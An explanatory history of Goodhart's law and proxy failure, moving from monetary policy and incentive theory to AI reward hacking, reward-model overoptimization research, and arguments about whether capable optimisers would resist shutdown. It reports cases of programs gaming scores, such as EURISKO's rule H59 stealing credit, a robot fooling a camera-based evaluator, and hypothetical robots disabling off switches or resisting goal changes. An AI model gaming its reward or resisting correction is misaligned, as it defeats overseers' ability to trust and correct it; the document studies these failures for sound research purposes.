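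Goodhart (2014) explains in *Competition and Credit Control* that the gap between lending and deposit rates had been constant throughout the period covered by the old data, so no equation fitted to those data could show what would happen when the gap changed. One of the Bank's remedies made matters worse. It could require banks to place "special deposits" with it, which was meant to leave them short of funds and slow their lending. Instead, they bid harder for deposits, which narrowed the gap and made borrowing to redeposit more attractive, so the intended negative feedback became positive feedback.

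At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart joked that a pattern found in past figures would "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He had noticed that in most countries such patterns failed worst for whichever money total the central bank targeted. The version people usually quote today comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

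Strathern's version is broader than the British evidence supports. Companies moved their money because the reform made it profitable, and nobody was paying them to raise M3. The episode shows more directly that a relationship observed under one set of rules may not hold when the rules change.

Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why economists should expect this. Suppose inflation has varied unpredictably around 2%, and each point above what people expect lowers unemployment by half a point. Past figures will show unemployment one point lower in years of 4% inflation than in years of 2%. A government that holds inflation at 4% to get this benefit will soon lose it, because people will come to expect 4% and set wages accordingly. The relationship in the past figures described their behaviour correctly only under the old policy. Goodhart regards this "Lucas critique" as the core of his own law.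 He thinks the law is slightly more general because it also covers the authorities, who may overlook manipulation to claim success.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Kerr's universities could reward teaching as well as research if they could measure teaching. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what an employer should do when it cannot measure part of a job.

Take a teacher who prepares pupils for a test and also encourages their curiosity, and who willingly does some of each for a fixed salary. A bonus for test results increases the effort that goes into the test, but each extra unit of that effort takes *s* units away from curiosity. The teacher keeps adding test effort until the strain of one more unit equals the bonus. That unit is worth having only if its value exceeds the strain plus the value of the lost curiosity, so

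best bonus = value of test effort − *s* × value of effort on curiosity

If a unit of either is worth 10 and *s* is zero, the best bonus is the full 10. If *s* is 0.8, it falls to 2. If *s* stays at 0.8 but curiosity is worth 15, the formula gives −2, so a school that cannot charge teachers for good results should pay no bonus. Luck in the results lowers the best bonus further, since teachers dislike pay that varies by chance.

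In Holmström and Milgrom's starkest case, a worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task then leads the worker to put all their effort into it. If the measured work is worthless without some unmeasured work, a fixed salary is best. This result holds only if the worker would do something useful without a bonus. An employer can also split the job, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another person the rest.

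### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant, who were writing partly about AI, separated four mechanisms that people had been calling Goodhart's law.

Their "regressional" mechanism comes from noise. Suppose that an applicant's test score is ability plus luck, which are independent and both normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. Someone scores 3. Because ability and luck have the same distribution, each accounts for half of the score on average, so the applicant's expected ability is 1.5. In general,

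expected ability = score × variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of luck)

If luck had three times the variance of ability, the expected ability of someone who scored 3 would be 0.75. An employer should still prefer a score of 3 to a score of 2, but should not expect an ability of 3.

Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose a clerical error adds 100 points to one score in a thousand. The top scorer among 10,000 applicants will almost certainly be someone with one of these errors, and their expected ability will be about 1.1. Without the errors, the top scorer's expected ability would be about 2.7.

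Chance may also explain part of what Goodhart saw. Each central bank chose the money total with the steadiest record, and that record was probably steadiest partly by chance. The total was therefore likely to become less steady afterwards, even if nobody changed their behaviour.

"Extremal" failure occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which people learned how the proxy behaves. Suppose *x* sacks of fertilizer increase a crop by *x* − *x*²/10 tonnes. In trials with up to one sack, a straight line predicting an increase of *x* tonnes is accurate to within 0.1 tonnes. At ten sacks, the line predicts an increase of ten tonnes, but the actual increase is zero. Sometimes the process itself also changes outside the familiar range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind, which varies with height differently above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

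In the "causal" mechanism, acting to improve the measure changes what the measure is related to. A wind map may correctly show the best place for a windmill, but a large group of windmills slows the wind and makes the map wrong. This can happen even if the builder understood everything correctly beforehand. The flash-crash program's use of trading volume is another example.

"Adversarial" failure involves someone with different aims. The usual example is a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them, though Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as doubtful. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, describe a similar case in Hanoi. In 1902 French officials who feared plague began paying for dead rats. The corpses piled up, so the officials paid for tails instead, at one cent each. Tailless rats soon appeared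 in the city, perhaps because hunters had released them to breed, and some residents started rat farms. When the payments ended, the farmers let their rats go and the rat population surged.

An adversary can also exploit a measure without receiving any reward from the people who set it. If an employer's hiring test partly measures interview technique, a political group could coach only its own supporters in that technique. The employer would then hire more of them while believing it was selecting for ability.

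Each mechanism calls for a different remedy. Averaging several tests reduces the effect of luck, but counting Hanoi's rat tails twice would have given the same total. The error about fertilizer would show up in a trial with ten sacks, but testing one windmill would not show how fifty would affect the wind.

### The search for a single explanation

John and colleagues propose that one process, which they call proxy failure, underlies all these cases. Somebody or something must reward or select on the basis of the proxy, and some ways of raising the proxy must serve the goal less well than others. People could earn the rat bounty by catching rats, which helped the city, or by farming them, which did not. Because actions that raise only the proxy are often easier, rewards tend to shift effort towards them.

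A measure can fail in this way without anyone intending it. The brain uses dopamine, a chemical signal, as a rough measure of value. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, which strengthens the habit of taking them. Peahens choose mates partly by tail size, which may once have been a good sign of health. Males with larger tails left more offspring, so tails grew over generations.

John and colleagues also argue that proxies are hard to avoid because people often cannot observe what they want, cannot foresee every consequence of an action, and need a single scale to rank their options. They predict that proxies will diverge more readily from the goals they stand for in more complex systems, but acknowledge that this still needs rigorous testing.

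One published reply objects that words such as "goal" and "agent" bring back the intentions that a general theory should do without, and suggests using the language of control theory instead. In those terms, a controller receives a signal about a system it is trying to control, but that system is also a controller and adjusts to the first. Which of them has failed depends on whose aims the observer adopts. For example, Hanoi's bounty failed the officials but worked well for the rat farmers.

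That description fits the rat farmers and the banks, but not the applicant with a lucky score, because luck does not change in response to the employer. John and colleagues' wider account can include luck as another cause of high scores unrelated to ability. But it then explains the cases only by their common feature, selection on an imperfect measure. An official who wants to repair a particular measure still has to find out which mechanism caused the failure.

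Fernández-Dols (2024) rejects the idea that proxies fail or succeed. In this view, most proxies are attempts to translate vague goals into exact numbers, which is impossible, and a proxy "succeeds" for as long as a society is willing to keep up the illusion. This objection is fair when the goal is good education, which people define in many ways, but much weaker for Hanoi, where the number of rats was a definite quantity and the bounty did not reduce it.

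### Using a proxy without maximizing it

The philosopher Sven Neth blames the failure of proxies on maximizing them. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) builds on a theorem from AI research about objectives that leave something out. If everything worth having competes for limited resources, maximizing such an objective drives whatever it omits to the lowest possible level.

In Neth's simplest example, the true value of a situation is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. The proxy is happiness alone. In the table, happiness and beauty both start at 3. Happiness first increases by using the spare resources, and then increases further by reducing beauty.

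| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises all the way down the table, but the true value peaks and then falls, which is over-optimisation. Over the last quarter-point gain in happiness, beauty falls by two points. Stopping at 3.58 would have given a good result, even with the same incomplete measure.

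Maximizing the proxy does not always make people worse off. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, the true value ends slightly higher, at 4.25 instead of 4. Neth shows that harm is certain in the long run if, for some omitted feature, every possible situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The result does not establish how soon the harm will come.

A proxy can therefore remain useful when people push it only moderately and within the range they have tested. A set point helps because effort stops once the measure reaches it, although people still have to choose it well. Weak rewards help for the reason Holmström and Milgrom gave. A measure is also safer when the only practical way to raise it is to do what people want, as with signals that a weak animal cannot fake.

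A proxy may keep some of its value while people inflate it. If every teacher adds ten points to every mark, the marks still rank pupils correctly until the highest marks reach the maximum. John and colleagues add that a measure can fail only so far when the people who set it face pressure of their own. A company that rewards useless work may lose customers, whereas a public office can sometimes keep doing so for years.

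Neth's most practical suggestion is to pursue a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires much less than fully measuring the true objective, but somebody still has to notice the decline, which may come late or have another cause. John and colleagues point out that a continuous census of Hanoi's rats was not feasible. Officials could still have occasionally counted the rats in a few randomly chosen sewers, without tying anyone's pay to the result.

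## 1983–2024: Learning machines that gamed their scores

Like the Hanoi residents who farmed rats for the bounty, computer programs have found unhelpful ways to earn a high score. Unlike the residents, they did so without understanding the score's purpose. Programmers first described such cases as bugs. Later researchers measured the effect and proved theorems about when a proxy is safe to pursue.

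### EURISKO

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, later at Stanford University, conceived EURISKO, a program to discover new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Each concept and rule had a number called its Worth, with a maximum of 1,000. In a war game described by the journalist George Johnson, EURISKO lowered the energy gun's Worth from an initial 500 to 100 after armour stopped the gun in simulated battles. The program also recorded which rule had created each new concept.

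Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes a rule called H59 that the program had written. H59 soon reached a Worth of 999, and Lenat could not at first see what made it so good. He watched it closely and found that it was getting credit for other rules' successes by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO produced a valuable conjecture.

The factory worker who held the thermometer under the cold tap lowered its reading without cooling the nitroglycerin. H59 likewise changed the record of merit without discovering anything. Lenat found this hard to prevent, because EURISKO's rules could alter any of its code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not change it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls interference with the process that produces the reward "reward tampering"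 and treats it as a special case of reward hacking.

Another rule was that EURISKO should delete all heuristics written by the machine because they were terrible. This rule happened to be one of the first it deleted, which ended the problem.

Lenat also used the program to design a fleet for a 1981 tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game with about 200 pages of rules. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Some of its designs exploited oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet won, the organizers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

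Lenat acknowledged that the program had found loopholes and had learned little about real naval warfare. This did no harm because the objective was to win the tournament. A navy using the same game to choose its ships would have had a different objective, and the same designs would have failed.

EURISKO's feedback loop included Lenat. After every 12 hours or so of running time, he looked through its results, removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He could also notice undeserved Worth, as he did with H59. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory.

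### A bicycle that rode in circles

A program rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never get there by trial and error, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used it to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal.

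In the first experiments, the program earned a reward for driving towards the goal but received no penalty for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Suppose that the reward is one point per metre of progress and the goal is far away. A lap with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer to the goal, which earns about 60 points, and then takes it back without losing any. The bicycle can repeat this for as long as the trial lasts.

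Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four places with a goal at the end. Each move between places loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. A designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each forward move between places. A detour of one step forward and one step back now earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle scores more by delaying its arrival at the goal. The table compares this with a bonus that also takes away 3 points for each backward move.

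| Route from the first place to the goal | Original reward | Bonus for forward moves only | Bonus forward, equal penalty back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours first | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| A hundred detours first | −103 | 206 | −94 |

With a bonus for forward moves and no penalty, the route that scores worst under the original reward scores best. The version with the penalty adds exactly 9 points to every route's original score, so the ranking doesn't change.

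Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the machine moves from *s* to a new state *s*′, it receives an additional reward of

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor for each step of delay. In the table, γ is 1 and the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The goal also has 9, so the last move brings no bonus.

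To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the bonuses along a path *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, discounting each later one:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If γ is below 1 and the task goes on indefinitely, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This depends only on the starting state, so the bonuses change every policy's total by the same amount. If γ is 1, the sum is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. This is zero for any circuit, which removes the incentive to ride the bicycle in circles. The undiscounted version of the theorem also requires every policy to reach the same final state eventually.

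Ng and colleagues showed that any bonus without this form can change the best policy in some task, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the task.

The best potential for a state is the total reward that a perfect policy would earn from that state. With this potential, a learner would need to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows the value before solving the task, but an estimate can help, such as a number that rises as the learner gets closer to the goal. A poor estimate may slow learning, but it leaves the best policy unchanged.

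### The boat in the lagoon

The theorem takes the original reward as correct. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case in which the reward was faulty. A program learned to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for making progress. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would reflect success in the race.

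In a boat-racing game, the program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, and it didn't finish the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not based on a potential, which explains why the boat went in circles. Correcting that would not have been enough to make the boat race, because the designers also needed a reward for finishing. If all the points had come from a potential function and the game had awarded nothing for finishing, every route would have earned the same total, and the program would have had nothing to learn.

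*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proved with a simple model that even a small reward for an intermediate step can outweigh a large one for the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes 1,000 steps each time, for an average of 0.1 points a step. If a mistaken reward gives 5 points for every step spent at a halfway point, the policy with the highest average reward stays there permanently.

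OpenAI suggested that very little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. But human judgement can also be misled. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, which earned it undeserved reward from a reward model trained on people's judgements. Developers soon used such models to train chatbots, which raised the question of how far they could raise a chatbot's score before its answers got worse.

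### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced expensive human ratings with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers for a proxy's score and used the gold model to check whether the answers had actually improved. People training a real chatbot do not have this independent check at every step.

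They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance *d* between the original language model and the improved one:

*d* = √KL

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the natural logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become, averaged over the improved model's answers. If every answer the model gives has become ten times as likely, KL is ln 10, or about 2.3, and *d* is about 1.5.

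The simplest way to use a proxy is best-of-*n* selection, in which the model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. KL is then ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The scale starts at zero, the average for the original model, and one unit is a standard deviation. At first the score rises at a rate of α for each unit of distance, but the β term grows with the square of the distance and eventually dominates. The peak is at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the gold score peaks at *d* = 5 and returns to zero at *d* = 10. The table compares this with a worse proxy.

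| Distance *d* | Answers to choose from | Gold score, β = 0.1 | Gold score, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 | −20 |

These values of α and β are illustrative, and nobody could generate enough answers for the last two rows. The largest real experiment used 60,000 answers, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, so the larger experiment tested whether it held beyond that range.

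Reinforcement learning moves a model much further than selection does for the same gain. Its gold scores followed a similar curve, *d*(α − β log *d*). With both methods, larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could be optimised further before gold scores fell. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This suggests that a more capable model did not exploit the proxy any faster, though the comparison covered only two sizes.

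Normally distributed random errors cannot explain the fall, because with them a higher score would still mean higher expected quality, as it did for the job applicants. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, a mechanism Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

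Training a new reward model on fresh comparisons during optimization should therefore help. If α and β stayed the same and the distances added up, splitting the optimization into *k* equal rounds would raise the final gold score from reinforcement learning by β*d* log *k*. The researchers derived this from their curve and did not test it.

The experiments leave out the error that arises when people prefer an answer that only looks good, as they sometimes do, because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also said that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

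Later work has found the same pattern with other methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

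### Objectives that leave something out

The curves describe particular experiments, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked more generally when a fixed proxy must eventually do harm. Neth built the example of happiness and beauty on their theorem.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety, and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

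Suppose that revenue and engagement both start at 2, and variety and well-being at 6, for a total of 16. Revenue and engagement can rise at first without lowering the other two, but beyond a certain point they can rise only if variety and well-being fall. If the features in each pair change together, the total peaks at 20, when all four are at 5. Maximizing the proxy raises revenue and engagement to 7.1 each but reduces variety and well-being to zero, so the total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start.

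The theorem assumes that people value every feature, that all the features compete for limited resources, and that the optimiser eventually raises the proxy as far as it can go. It also assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Under these assumptions, optimising any proxy that omits a feature will make people arbitrarily badly off if that feature can fall low enough, whichever method the optimiser uses. In the example, the loss is limited because variety and well-being cannot fall below zero.

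Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that two changes can prevent the harm. One is to hold every omitted feature at its present value, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard, since designers usually omit a feature because they cannot measure it or have not thought of it.

The second is to revise the proxy regularly. At each stage, people choose the features that will add most to the true value for the resources they use. In the example, they choose revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5, and then they should stop. The guarantee holds only if the optimiser wastes nothing. If it might destroy a great deal of variety for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. The optimiser must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and leave them able to revise the proxy. Wiener had asked for much the same in 1960, and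 the theorem gives conditions under which it is enough.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues looked for a proxy that would need no supervision. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Improving the score on an unhackable proxy can never make the true result worse.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it gives no points for the kitchen. It sometimes ranks equally good plans differently, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

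That is true only while the robot follows definite plans. Suppose it may also toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. This policy earns an average of half a point under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen earns nothing under the proxy but a full point under the true reward, so the proxy is now hackable.

According to the main theorem, if a machine may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score, like the useless program in Samuel's footnote. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so small changes in the probabilities can turn any difference between two rewards into a disagreement about which policy is better. The result still holds when only policies that score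 close to the maximum are considered. If the machine chooses from a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that the definition is very strict. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. Calling a proxy hackable therefore means only that pursuing it could do harm. Skalse and colleagues nevertheless concluded that developers should limit the available policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or find methods that do not optimise a reward. They also advised developers to test a policy before using it, regardless of its score in training.

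### Is it enough to limit the optimisation?

One way to limit optimisation is to stop early. Skalse and colleagues review work in which the true reward sometimes rises with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapses, so stopping only after a decline begins may be too late. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2023) derived a rule for stopping before any decline is possible.

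The rule treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward is a direction, and training moves the point. Suppose the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is then within φ + θ of the true reward, so it cannot reduce the true reward while φ + θ is below 90°. Training first moves the point straight along the proxy's direction, then turns when the point reaches the limits of what any policy can do. If θ is 30°, training should stop once it has turned by 60°.

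In the experiments this rule prevented over-optimisation every time, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It guards against the worst true reward that θ allows, so it often stops while the actual true reward is still rising. Using it also requires knowing a limit on θ, which cannot be determined from the proxy alone.

Developers more often subtract a penalty proportional to KL, which discourages the model from moving far from the original during training. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked no better in their experiments than stopping training early, because the gold score at a given distance from the original model was the same with or without it. They warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

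In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that an error above *t* occurs with probability 1/*t*³ and is unrelated to the answer's true quality. An error above one million then occurs once in 10¹⁸ answers. If training shifts just 0.1% of the model's answers to ones with such errors, the average proxy score rises by more than 1,000 and the true quality stays the same. The KL divergence is about 0.03, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two answers. If the errors instead followed a standard normal distribution, equally rare answers would have errors of about 9, and the same shift would raise the average score by only about 0.009.

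Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty raises true quality too. The language reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the earlier theorem is more a warning about other rewards than an explanation of what had gone wrong with these models. That theorem also concerns the best policy under the penalty, which training may never find if the answers are as rare as in this example.

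Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used a less demanding standard than Skalse and colleagues. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, their definition starts from a reference policy, such as the model before training, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse by the true reward than the reference policy. Small ranking mistakes therefore don't matter, provided that training leaves people no worse off.

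A correlation of this kind gives some protection if a penalty measures change differently. Let ρ be the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that does not correlate with the true reward. Changing the policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². To calculate χ², take the relative change in how often each situation occurs, square it, and average over the reference policy. It follows that

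gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ

If ρ is 0.9, χ² is 1 and the proxy rises by 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the KL penalty with one based on χ².

The two measures give very different values for the heavy-tailed example. The shift makes some answers about 10¹⁵ times as likely as before. KL uses the logarithm of this ratio, which is about 35, so it hardly changes. But χ² depends on the square of the ratio and comes to about 10¹², so a penalty based on it would strongly discourage the shift. Whether limiting optimisation is enough therefore depends partly on which measure developers use.

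Developers can estimate ρ before training by having people judge a sample of the original model's answers, so it is easier to obtain than Karwowski and colleagues' angle. But the sample will almost certainly contain none of the one-in-10¹⁸ errors, and if the errors are heavy-tailed, the estimate may be much too high.

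## 2008–2026: Would a capable optimiser accept correction?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can safely use an incomplete proxy if they keep revising it and the optimiser leaves them able to do so. The second condition always held for Arthur Samuel's checkers program, because it could only choose moves on a board. A machine that plans in the wider world can also consider actions that affect its off switch or its objective. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether such a machine would take those actions to avoid correction.

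### The chess robot's off switch

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. The transcript of a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot plays no chess while it is off, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher than one that lets someone unplug it. The same reasoning applies to changes to its goal. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

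Stuart Russell made the same point in Scientific American in 2016 with a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, if it leaves the switch alone, and 95% if it disables the switch first. A robot that chooses plans only by their chance of success will disable the switch whenever it can do so with little risk to the task.

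This calculation requires the robot to predict what pressing the switch would do and to compare plans by their expected results, but it doesn't require a fear of death. A thermostat responds only to the present error, without predicting outcomes or comparing plans, so it does nothing to stop people from unplugging it, even if the room will get cold as a result.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into two general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be, so a very capable machine might have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged,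 becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. For software, Bostrom thought preserving the final goal was more basic than survival, since a program can copy itself. Such a program might let people switch off one copy but resist any change to the goal that all the copies share.

A machine may not stop even if its goal has a limit. Bostrom imagined one that has to make 32 paperclips and keeps checking that it has really made 32. Suppose it starts with a 1% doubt and each check halves the doubt. The first check adds 0.5 percentage points of certainty, the second adds 0.25, and each later check adds half as much as the one before. The machine goes on checking forever only if checking has no drawback. If the drawback of each check offsets a gain of 0.1 percentage points, the machine stops after three checks.

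Both writers listed exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its goals to make its promises credible, or because one of its final goals is about what its goals should be. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds that a system might accept a changed goal to avoid something worse, such as shutdown. This gives people some leverage, but only while they can carry out such a threat.

The argument also assumes that the machine has stable final goals that override everything else. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supposes a machine could have such goals. People often lack them. Omohundro cited the human desire for self-improvement as evidence, but *AI prediction case study 5* replies that some people have no such desire. Omohundro must therefore assume either that advanced machines would differ from those people or that those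 people would change if they became superintelligent.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied optimal policies, which earn a machine as much reward as possible, and worked out what these policies have in common across many different rewards.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One path leads to shutdown, which is permanent. The other leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the robot can settle in any of them. Shutdown and the three rooms each have a different reward, and the robot maximizes its long-run average reward. Of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards, 18 put the highest in a room, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for three quarters of the assignments. With 1,000 rooms, the share is 99.9%.

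The theorem generalizes this count. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a matching copy of another, then for any given rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning them favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This is what the paper means by "most reward functions", which counts possible rewards regardless of which ones people actually use.

Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s* and discount factor γ,

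power = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best total reward from *s* − reward at *s*)

where the average runs over reward functions and the factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

The result holds only for a far-sighted machine. A robot that considered only its next step would compare shutdown with the hallway, and each would have the higher reward in half the assignments. The proofs also assume a finite environment that the machine observes completely. Within these limits, Turner and colleagues concluded that machines maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. But they did not know when seeking power would mean taking it from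 others.

### Do the results apply to trained machines?

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers do not choose rewards at random, so the count of 18 to 6 does not give the probability that a real robot will avoid shutdown. A designer could put the highest reward on shutdown, but the robot would then shut down immediately and do no work. Most useful jobs require a machine to keep running. Omohundro had already given this reason to expect machines to avoid shutdown, and it is a better one than the count. The count also does not measure how hard it is to reward a robot both for doing the work and for stopping on request.

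Another objection is that training seldom produces an optimal policy, but optimality matters less than it seems. Suppose the robot at the fork heads for the best place 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. Averaged over the 24 assignments, it still ends at shutdown only a quarter of the time, because it mostly goes wherever the reward is highest. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved that a broad class of decision-makers tend to seek power if changing a setting can redirect them to different goals. This would not apply to a robot that had learned to stop on request, whatever its other rewards.

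*The Veto Variable* also describes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about the goals a machine learns in training. Many goals can be compatible with the same training. If the training never involved shutdown, it doesn't determine how much the machine values shutdown, and most of the compatible goals will favour some other outcome over shutdown in a new situation. The conclusion therefore depends on which compatible goals training tends to produce and whether developers included shutdown in the training.

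In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine Bostrom's list. He found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and leave it more choices later. He found no bias towards the other items on the list, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. At the fork, for example, the robot probably avoids shutdown, but it is equally likely to enter each room or shut down, so the count gives no reason to expect it to enter the one room where it would harm people. However, avoiding shutdown is enough to prevent correction.

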